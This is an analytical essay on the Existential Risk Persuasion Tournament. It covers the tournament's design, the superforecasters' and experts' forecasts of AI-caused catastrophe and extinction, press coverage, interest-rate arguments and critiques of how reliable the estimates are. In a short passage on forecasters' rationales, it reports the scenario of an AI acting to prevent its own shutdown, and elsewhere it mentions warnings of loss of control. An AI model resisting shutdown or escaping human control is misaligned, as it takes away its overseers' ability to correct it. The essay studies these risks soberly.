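# How AI risk skeptics and the press used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

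## What the tournament asked and what it found

People who doubt that AI will wipe out humanity often cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, for two claims that are hard to reconcile. Some say the best forecasters considered the danger and judged it small, while others say the contest shows that nobody's estimate on such a question should be trusted.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. FRI is a research group led by the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, who is known for earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated how likely AI, nuclear war and other causes were to kill much of humanity, or almost all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and had four months to try to change each other's minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra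 Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the idea came partly from *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal odds for each threat. Many people were quoting Ord's table, and Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare it with.

### The participants

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, generalists whom Tetlock had identified in earlier research for their very accurate answers to short-run questions, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. The other 80 were domain experts in AI (32 people), biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two totals are almost certainly swapped.

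The tournament's "experts" were a loosely defined group. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wrote to laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked its own contacts to pass the invitation on. It received about 500 applications, which research assistants sorted by field. Karger calls the group a convenience sample and concedes that its members were probably younger than the word "expert" suggests. A reader commenting on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement.

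Karger is not sure this means the expert numbers are too high, because selection could have worked in both directions. The most alarmed experts may have had no time for a four-month exercise. Three superforecasters declined the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions were not worth their time, and their absence would have pushed the superforecasters' median up.

### Four stages and two kinds of payment

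In the first stage everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. FRI then put people into teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and asked them to discuss and revise. In the third stage it merged these into mixed teams, which argued on an online platform and wrote up a rationale, a summary of the main arguments on each side. In the last stage each team saw the forecasts of the other teams and could update once more. Everyone had to answer the core questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on matters like AI benchmarks and the cost of the largest training run. (Questions about pathogens stayed out of the main tournament, because FRI's funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas, and went into separate surveys.)

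FRI paid for persuasion and for accuracy. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners got cash. For the short-run questions FRI put money in escrow, to pay out in 2024 and 2030 according to a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that makes honesty the best policy. The Brier score is the standard example. It charges a forecaster the squared distance between the stated probability $p$ and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who really believes the chance is $q$ expects to pay

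$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

and that sum is smallest when $p = q$. Shading the answer up or down only costs money.

None of this helps with forecasts about 2100, because nobody will adjust a forecast today for ten dollars due in 78 years, and nobody would be alive to be penalized for being wrong about extinction. Before the XPT opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Their solution was reciprocal scoring. On each long-run question, participants also predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers, and they scored better the closer those predictions came.

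The method assumes that if the target group is trying hard to find the truth, a good guess at the truth is also a good guess at the group's answer. It therefore depends on the choice of group. Karger observes that someone asked to predict what a random New Yorker thinks about an obscure technical matter would do well to say 50%, and would learn nothing. The evidence for the method is an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public forecast short-run questions. Five hundred gave forecasts without an incentive, 500 were paid for closeness to the real outcome, and 500 were rewarded for matching what superforecasters would say. Both incentivised groups beat the first and were about equally accurate. The result is encouraging, but superforecasters' track record is on short-run questions and does not extend to the year 2100.

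Most people who cite the XPT miss that its best-known long-run figures are participants' stated beliefs, with no money depending directly on the answers. Hadshar lists incentives among the tournament's advantages over older expert surveys. But each participant gave a personal forecast alongside the two predictions about other people, and only the predictions counted toward the reciprocal score. According to Karger, FRI's report relies mainly on the personal forecasts.

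### The numbers for 2100

FRI spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to human extinction. In the XPT, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that the population falls below 5,000. This definition of extinction is narrower than the "existential catastrophe" of Ord's book, which also covers a world where people survive but humanity's long-term prospects are permanently lost. Ord's 10% for AI over the coming century therefore can't be compared directly with the XPT's extinction figures, though people often do so.

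The table gives each group's median, which is the middle answer when the group's answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The all-cause figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, and the AI figures are from Hadshar.

| Probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, all causes | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
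| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

"Experts" means experts from all fields in the first two rows but only AI experts in the AI rows, where 30 answered on catastrophe and 29 on extinction. The rows are easy to mix up, and even Karger at one point in the interview gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI extinction.

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of about eight for extinction from AI and by a factor of between five and six for catastrophe. When FRI asked about extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid strike, both groups gave virtually the same answer, around 0.004%. This suggests that the gap on AI isn't just a result of experts being gloomier about everything or worse at handling small probabilities. The groups agreed where the geological and astronomical record supplies a base rate, and disagreed about AI, which has none.

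The team rationales show some of what forecasters disagreed about. Those with low forecasts doubted that progress would continue at its recent pace, and thought that people would refuse to hand critical systems to an AI they considered risky. On extinction in particular, they argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Those with high forecasts answered that there were many routes to disaster (engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains), that an AI might act first to prevent its own shutdown, and that it might need to succeed only once.

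The experts and superforecasters were much closer on the technology itself. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But AI experts saw a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%. A good part of the disagreement was therefore about how capable machines would affect the world once they existed.

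A median also hides the spread of opinion within a group, so FRI sorted the participants by their concern about AI and compared the top third with the bottom third. The two thirds disagreed about the danger to humanity but gave very similar forecasts on the short-run questions.

All these figures are opinions as of 31 October 2022, when the forecasts closed. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

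### Few people changed their minds

The tournament offered prize money for persuasion, but very little took place. Human extinction from AI by 2100 was one of the few questions on which the groups drew closer. AI experts went from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times, which left the two groups far apart for most practical purposes.

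Karger puts little weight even on this shift. It passes the usual test of statistical significance only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which is hard to justify when the forecasters had spent months arguing in teams. News during those months may also have moved the experts. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks this is a serious problem for measuring changes of mind but a small one for the final medians, because those who stayed barely moved and those who left probably wouldn't have moved either, though the claim about those who left is a guess.

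The format was probably one reason opinions moved so little. One participant, commenting under FRI's announcement, recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the original reasoning was no longer fresh. Karger, who read the exchanges as they came in, thought some were excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing over something neither understood. Repeatedly, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would end.

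Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. Ideal reasoners who exchanged evidence for four months should have moved toward each other. People who look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and who feel freer to do so when they can't be proved wrong for a long time, would behave much as the participants did. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. This explanation fits the data, but it accounts better for why the worried participants held to their views than for why the superforecasters held to theirs just as firmly.

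### What the authors left open

FRI did report one pattern that favours the low numbers. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. Hadshar writes that this would justify leaning toward the lower figures if people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the future. That assumption is doubtful, and the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also won their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They are a small circle who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so familiarity might explain the whole advantage.

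Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies between 0.38% and 3%. Both groups could be too high, or both too low, and there is very little research on how well anyone handles probabilities this small. A survey that FRI ran alongside the tournament shows how bad the problem might be. Several hundred members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, which is between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. FRI then showed the same people a short list of unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. Follow-up work found that some respondents were just choosing the lowest number on the list, so the new figure is no more believable than the old one. At the time of the interview, FRI had not yet tried this on superforecasters or experts. They presumably have firmer views and more practice with odds,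 so they would probably move less, but how much less is unknown.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the full report on the tournament, reports a large disagreement and leaves open why neither side gave way. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did not name a winner. Superforecasters earned the title on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has tested them over decades. FRI planned to score the forecasts as they fell due in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and to see whether the people who did well early on held any particular view of the long run. After the first batch resolved, FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reported a correlation close to zero between early accuracy and long-run views.

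## What The Economist and other outlets told their readers

FRI published its 755-page report on the XPT on 10 July 2023. Six weeks earlier, hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so editors had an obvious use for the tournament's forecasts. The Economist and Vox both covered the report the day it came out and gave readers quite different impressions of it.

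### "More optimistic"

In its subheading, The Economist described superforecasters as "more optimistic about the future than AI experts". *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, a short notice on the digital-policy site dig.watch, quotes the figures The Economist printed. They are the tournament's median forecasts for AI-caused catastrophe and extinction by 2100, correctly rounded.

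The subheading and the figures only compare two groups. To conclude from them that "the fear is overblown", a reader has to assume that the superforecasters are more credible, which FRI declined to say. The dig.watch notice also describes a disagreement, over matters such as how society would respond to AI, without favoring either side.

Matthews (2023), in Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*, also called the superforecasters "more optimistic", as did Melton in *Fight Club*, a short item in the magazine Luckbox. The phrase is accurate about the median forecasts but doubtful as a description of the forecasters. Superforecasters were no more optimistic than experts about dangers like asteroids, and they were less optimistic about clean energy. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50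 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 (it cost $7.50). Experts had also expected nearly twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as superforecasters had. These are only two questions, but the pattern looks more like a tendency to expect less change, good or bad, than like optimism.

### Vox in 2023

Melton thought readers might find the results "reassuring, terrifying or anything in between". Matthews, who was less neutral, called the medians for all causes combined "astonishingly large risks". The Economist had compared superforecasters with experts, but Matthews compared both groups' figures with everyday dangers. He wrote that the experts' figures give humanity worse odds of reaching 2100 than a man with prostate cancer has of living another five years, and that the superforecasters' figures put the chance of extinction above the average person's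 chance of being audited by the US tax authority.

These comparisons mix time spans. Audit rates are normally yearly, while the superforecasters' 1% covers 78 years, which comes to about 1 in 7,800 a year if the danger stays constant. Matthews also asked whether losing a tenth of humanity in one event could really be more likely than dying on the first pull in Russian roulette, a chance of about 17%. The experts' estimate of 20% is higher than that, but the superforecasters' 9% is only about half of it.

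"Large" is a fair word for a 1% chance that nearly everyone dies. But Matthews used it for all threats combined, and the 0.38% that skeptics quote is for AI alone, so the two articles don't contradict each other.

After calling the risks astonishing, Matthews asked whether to believe the numbers at all. He had opened with Tetlock's finding that the best forecasters can beat subject-matter experts "in some circumstances", which gives readers a reason to side with the lower figures. He then undercut much of that reason by pointing out that the superforecasters earned their record on short-run questions in tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. FRI concedes in its report that what worked then might not work at other times. This objection is sound, and it counts as much against using the superforecasters to overrule the experts as against trusting either group.

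Matthews next argued that estimated risk tends to fall as people learn more about a threat. Forecasters rated AI the most likely cause of extinction, and a rogue AI, unlike nuclear bombs and pathogens, has no history to learn from. He inferred that the estimate for AI would come down too. The tournament gives this little support, because he was comparing different threats at one moment rather than following one estimate over time. The people who knew most about each threat were also more worried about it. Nuclear experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction by nuclear war, and other experts gave 0.19%. For AI the figures were 3% and 2%. Selection may explain this, since people who fear a threat are more likely to study it, but the figures are still evidence against his argument.

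Even if Matthews was right that the number would probably fall, it wouldn't follow that 3% was too high. A forecaster who expects an estimate to be lower on average next year should lower it now. But someone at 3% can consistently see a 90% chance of dropping to 1%, as long as they also see a 10% chance of rising to 21%, because the average is still 3%.

The evidence since then is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives expert forecasts of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for a catastrophe linked to AI. These are lower than the XPT experts' 12%, but that figure ran to 2100 and came from a different panel. In the same month, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, the researcher in the headline, now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible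 loss of control "in the very near term". This is only one person's view, and losing control is not the same event as extinction. Still, three years of learning about AI have not produced the general relief that Matthews expected.

### The 42%

Matthews also worried about groupthink. He wrote that 42% of "respondents" had been to an effective altruism meetup, and that members of the movement, with which he identifies, are as prone to bubbles as anyone. The 42% probably applies only to the experts, since the reader's comment under FRI's announcement gave that figure for them alone. Only 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup, so the share of all participants would be about a quarter if everyone answered the question.

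In Matthews's version, the groupthink argument casts doubt on the whole exercise. With the correct percentages, it applies mainly to the experts, and so to the size of the gap. A skeptic then has some reason to discount the experts' 3% but hardly any to distrust the 0.38%.

Even against the experts it is weak evidence, because one visit to a meetup counts the same as ten years of membership. As Matthews granted, people who study extinction would also naturally know a movement that has long cared about it. His article has better evidence of shared opinion. Karger told him that worried participants said they were deferring to Toby Ord and to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts when advanced AI will arrive. If many forecasters take their number from these two, their agreement adds little to what the two had already said.

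### What interest rates can tell

The last of Matthews's doubts came from the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had argued in January 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. Their starting point is a standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is expected economic growth. $\rho$ measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and $\sigma$ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. People who expect to be far richer or dead soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest to attract their money. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 1\%$, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the real rate from 3% to 31%. The actual rate on 30-year US bonds was 1.6%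 at the end of 2022.

Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI is a long way off, or investors are badly mistaken and are forgoing about a trillion dollars in US government bonds alone. Matthews gave his readers the first conclusion, and added that people with billions at stake have every reason to bet correctly. He acknowledged that investors had failed to anticipate the pandemic in December 2019. But he explained only the argument based on wealth and left out the one based on extinction, which is the one that bears on the XPT's main question.

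This effect is too small to show which group was right. A probability $P$ of extinction over $T$ years, spread evenly, adds roughly $-\ln(1-P)/T$ to $\rho$. Over 78 years, that is 0.04 percentage points for the AI experts' 3% and 0.005 for the superforecasters' 0.38%. The 30-year rate had been below zero in March 2022, so it moved by more than 1.6 points within the year for reasons unrelated to extinction risk. Low rates are evidence against the view that AI will probably kill everyone within a decade or two, but hardly anyone in the tournament held that view.

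The risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors can instead lower interest rates. People save more when they fear a bad future they expect to live through, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. An investor who believed the experts' 12% forecast for catastrophe might buy more government bonds, which would lower the rate.

Matthews's inference holds up better when it relies on growth. In early 2023, investors did not seem to expect an economic transformation within about ten years. Neither did the XPT's participants, whose median dates for advanced AI were 2046 and 2060, so bond prices did not obviously conflict with their forecasts.

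Critics of the argument also doubt that investors who expect AI soon would move interest rates. A bet on rising rates ties up money until the winner is either dead or so rich that the gain hardly matters. Each of these investors would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending doesn't shift a national bond market.

Later research has made bond yields harder to interpret as a signal. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. On the simple theory, impressive models should push yields up. Instead, yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier.

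In the economists' basic model, the average release corresponded to a drop of either about 0.05 percentage points in expected yearly growth or about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or an end to scarcity. The second figure is more than twice the yearly risk of AI extinction implied by the XPT experts' 3%, so it is hard to believe that fading fear of extinction explains the falls in yields. Andrews and Farboodi list other possible explanations, such as AI shifting wealth toward rich households that save a lot, or improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. They conclude that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, but that their data can't show which future investors expect. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates the picture further, because it found that yields rose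 around releases of models that anyone can download and fell around the others.

In a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still explaining why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth. A Reuters columnist thinks long-term bonds "may finally be repricing" for AI, but attributes this to spending plans and their economic consequences, along with inflation from oil prices. Higher rates with those causes would also be weak evidence about extinction. Matthews could reasonably cite the bond market on how soon powerful AI might come, at least in 2023, but it is a poor check on forecasts of how dangerous AI would be.

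### Vox in 2025

In 2023 Matthews had hoped the questions due in 2024 would give "a much better sense" of whom to trust. After those questions resolved, Vox published *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), whose headline continued, "They were all wrong." The article opens with two well-informed people whose views had moved in opposite directions. François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of machine reasoning and has a reputation as a skeptic, had come to expect general AI sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had grown more doubtful that models would soon learn on the job as people do. The article then presents the tournament as a promising way to decide between such views.

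The headline is right about the direction of the error, since both groups underestimated AI, but "all" is too strong. On average, the experts had given a 24.6% chance to the results that AI systems reached on four benchmarks, and the superforecasters had given 9.7%. Giving an event a one-in-four chance doesn't make a forecaster wrong if it happens. For one of the four, a reading-comprehension test, the experts had given the result a 43.5% chance.

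The two Vox headlines suit different skeptics. The 2025 headline suits those who think nobody can forecast AI. It is less useful to those who think the danger is exaggerated, because the forecasters who gave lower estimates of danger were also further off on AI progress. And "all wrong" can't apply to the forecasts of extinction by 2100, since none of them has resolved.

### What the short notices dropped

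The shortest reports leave out most of what a reader needs to judge the figures. Penn Today's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, a one-line notice from the university where Tetlock teaches, describes the study as a forecast of an "Armageddon caused by artificial intelligence". It omits nuclear war, pandemics and the other threats, along with the finding that both groups considered AI the most likely of these to cause extinction.

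The notice on dig.watch gives four percentages and no definitions. The Second World War, which killed less than 4% of the world's population, would fall well short of the XPT's threshold for a "catastrophe", a word readers could take to mean something that happens every few years. The definition also has a five-year limit, and Matthews told his readers that FRI didn't ask about extinction from climate change partly because the damage would come too slowly to count.

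The most serious omission is the spread of opinion. The median forecast for extinction was 11% among the third of forecasters most concerned about AI and 0.115% among the least concerned third, almost a hundred times lower. Superforecasters and AI experts differed only by a factor of eight. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because sorting people by how worried they are is bound to produce a wide gap. But each third contained both experts and superforecasters. According to FRI's report, which Matthews quotes, the skeptics thought that claims of AI catastrophe required extraordinary evidence, while the worried thought skeptics should have to explain why a more intelligent rival would not overpower humanity. A headline that sets superforecasters against experts presents this as a disagreement between two professions, when much of the argument was over which side had the burden of proof.

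## Narayanan and Kapoor: the numbers are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever publishes the estimates. They are Princeton computer scientists who write a newsletter skeptical of large claims about AI. They object to governments using the estimates, but not to companies using them or to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that in a liberal democracy that justification shouldn't rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on openly released AI models, which would burden people now because of a speculative risk later.

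### Why they think only guesses are left

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a doubter by pointing to past cases, reasoning from a theory, or asking the doubter to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Insurers predict a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, which are called the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is never a single correct reference class and that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could be classed as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion. But Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much further from anything on record. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't predict from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI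 or lose control of it.

Even a large data set may not make an extinction estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal took data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extended the curve to a death toll equal to the whole human population. The result was a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this very seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the curve had to be extended by seven more.

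The risk from asteroids can be estimated from theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer from them how often large ones occur, and physics gives a rough idea of how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI, and the nearest attempts estimate how much computing a human-level machine would need by comparing it with the brain. That comparison is shaky, and it has no bearing on whether people would keep control of the machine.

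A forecaster who did have a model would still have to allow for its being wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked on this problem using risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument about it is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

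A calculation might put a risk at one in a billion but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the risk would be one in a thousand given a flaw, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the total, a thousand times the calculated risk. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasts have to be guesses, because no model can supply this added risk.

This is right, but it weakens very low estimates more than high ones. If an argument for a 3% risk had a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaw meant there was no risk, the estimate would only fall to 2.7%.

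### The XPT as their main exhibit

Narayanan and Kapoor call the XPT the "most elaborate and well-executed" exercise of its kind. The praise helps their argument, because if the best tournament produces numbers all over the place, the fault probably lies in the subject and not in the method. They give these figures for extinction from AI by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
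| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor read the superforecasters' lowest figure off a graph and couldn't distinguish it from zero, so they say only that the AI experts' 12% is at least a hundred times higher. This compares the top of the more worried group with the bottom of the less worried one, but even among the AI experts, the upper quartile is 48 times the lower quartile.

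titotal, who has done paid consulting for FRI and is also skeptical of existential risk, had gone through the individual answers and found an even wider spread. Leaving aside people who answered exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest. All but two of the 29 AI experts fell somewhere between one in a thousand and near certainty. The 100 billion sounds worse than it is, because a government would presumably treat one in a million and one in a trillion much the same. The range among the experts is more awkward. A 12% risk would justify measures that a 0.25% risk might not.

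Narayanan and Kapoor were most struck by the written rationales. Forecasters weren't using quantitative models, especially about what would happen once powerful AI existed. They speculated that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe people out, or that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. Few of them changed their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of 22 people, traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts mostly reflect what people believed before the tournament.

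Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the forecasters' expertise when they describe all of them as having deep knowledge of the topic. The superforecasters were generalists, and disagreement between specialists and generalists is weaker evidence that the forecasts are unreliable than disagreement among specialists.

They also suggest that different wording might have produced different numbers, and here they could have cited FRI's survey of the public, in which the median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when FRI asked the question differently. The median for extinction from all causes fell by a similar factor, from 5% to 1 in 15 million. (titotal quotes the passage correctly but then compares the 5% for all causes with the 1 in 30 million for AI.)

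FRI had switched from percentages to odds ("1 in X") and added its list of unlikely events at the same time, so the survey can't show which change mattered more. titotal points out that percentages may lead people to give higher estimates, since the percentages they see in daily life are nearly always between 1 and 100, and that the "1 in X" format may lead them to give estimates closer to lottery odds.

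Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus who had previously worked at FRI, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that changing numbers are "a feature, not a bug". She gave the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Metaculus forecasters put at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good case for tracking a forecast as evidence comes in, but the survey answers moved because FRI had changed the question, which Hickman doesn't address.

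### Two forecasters, F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a good track record as a substitute for reasoning that others can check. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, the record would be no reason to believe it. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers made a related concession in *Raising Awareness of Systemic Risk* (2022). Answering critics of superforecasting, they wrote that assessing tail risks, meaning very rare and very harmful outcomes, "never was the goal". They had designed the program to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that resolve quickly.

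Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable". Imagine two forecasters, F and G, whose events have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. With the Brier score, it would take around a trillion.

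These numbers depend on F and G forecasting "two different sets of events". One may happen to get events that are easy to call while the other gets near coin tosses, and this luck affects their scores far more than G's floor does. (Their footnote also leaves out constants. With these included, the log score needs about two billion forecasts.) Tournaments normally ask many people the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers whenever the true probability was above 1%, and the luck on those questions would cancel out.

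The calculation that follows is original and does not come from the essay or its critics. Let $e = 0.01$ be G's floor and $p$ the true probability, and suppose both forecasters answer the same questions. Their log scores differ only when $p < e$. If such an event happens, F loses $\ln(e/p)$ relative to G, and if it doesn't, F gains about $e - p$. F's average lead per question is therefore

$$\int_0^e \left[\,p \ln\frac{p}{e} + (e - p)\right] dp = -\frac{e^2}{4} + \frac{e^2}{2} = \frac{e^2}{4},$$

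and the variance of that lead is approximately

$$\int_0^e p \left(\ln\frac{p}{e}\right)^2 dp = \frac{e^2}{4}.$$

On a normal curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected total lead is 1.645 times its standard deviation. This happens at

$$N = 1.645^2 \times \frac{4}{e^2} \approx 108{,}000 \text{ questions}.$$

Only about 1,080 of these have a true probability under 1%, and the others contribute nothing. The normal curve slightly underestimates the number of questions needed, because the result depends on the five or so rare events that happen. Correcting for this raises the total to about 140,000 questions, including 1,400 about rare events. The Brier score needs roughly 80,000 questions before a similar correction, rather than a trillion.

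So a tournament on a thousand or more rare events could, in principle, detect this kind of overestimation. It would be a far bigger project than the XPT, with its 45 shorter-run questions, but not an absurd one.

The difficulty returns for smaller probabilities, because a lower floor takes more rare questions to detect. Catching a forecaster who never went below one in a million would take about eleven million rare questions. The reference-class objection also still applies, because a forecaster's accuracy about rare floods and bank failures would not be evidence of accuracy about AI.

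### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the numbers are inflated, one of which is selection. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI disaster, has become a way to show commitment. They think forecasters are selected too, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. This explanation fits the XPT's experts better than its superforecasters, since only 9% of the superforecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that they had been to an effective altruism meetup.

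Their next reason is the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something that never happens loses almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor say that unsure forecasters should therefore report the higher end of their range. In a footnote, they say more accurately that the score rewards reporting the mean.

A forecaster might be 90% sure that a risk is one in 10,000 but think there is a 10% chance that it is 3%. The median of those views is 0.01% and the mean is about 0.31%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what we mean by a true belief. But for this forecaster, 0.31% is the probability of the event and the right number to bet on, so the scoring hasn't inflated the forecast. The argument also barely applies to the XPT's figures for 2100, because FRI's rewards for those questions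 depended on separate predictions of other people's answers.

They also worry about those predictions. Now that FRI has published the medians, anyone rewarded for guessing what others will say can start from them. This could make later tournaments look more unanimous than the evidence warrants. The published medians can't have affected the 2022 tournament, though, and they would anchor low estimates as easily as high ones.

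Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging many forecasts removes shared biases. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters on the XPT questions that have resolved. Those are near-term questions, on which individual errors could cancel out. Taking the median would not remove a bias that all the forecasters shared about the year 2100.

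Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to examine reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. In a footnote, they say they find those reasons less persuasive and consider them out of scope, because people who want restrictions rely on high estimates and should have to defend them. This is a reasonable rule for debating a particular law, but it doesn't help determine whether the estimates are too high or too low. Anyone who cites the essay as evidence that they are too high is relying on a list that deliberately omits reasons they might be too low.

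titotal's list covers errors in both directions. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may think it humble to give Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. On the other side, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination in 2015 by supposing that he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Six coin tosses do come to about 2%, but a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. A forecaster who multiplies the steps to an AI disaster as though they were unrelated can go wrong in the same way, and will end up too low.

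### "To the extent that we put any stock into these estimates"

After printing the XPT medians, Narayanan and Kapoor say the numbers mainly reflect how much different samples of people "fret about AI". They add that if any of the estimates deserve weight, it is the superforecasters', because past research found that trained forecasters do better than domain experts.

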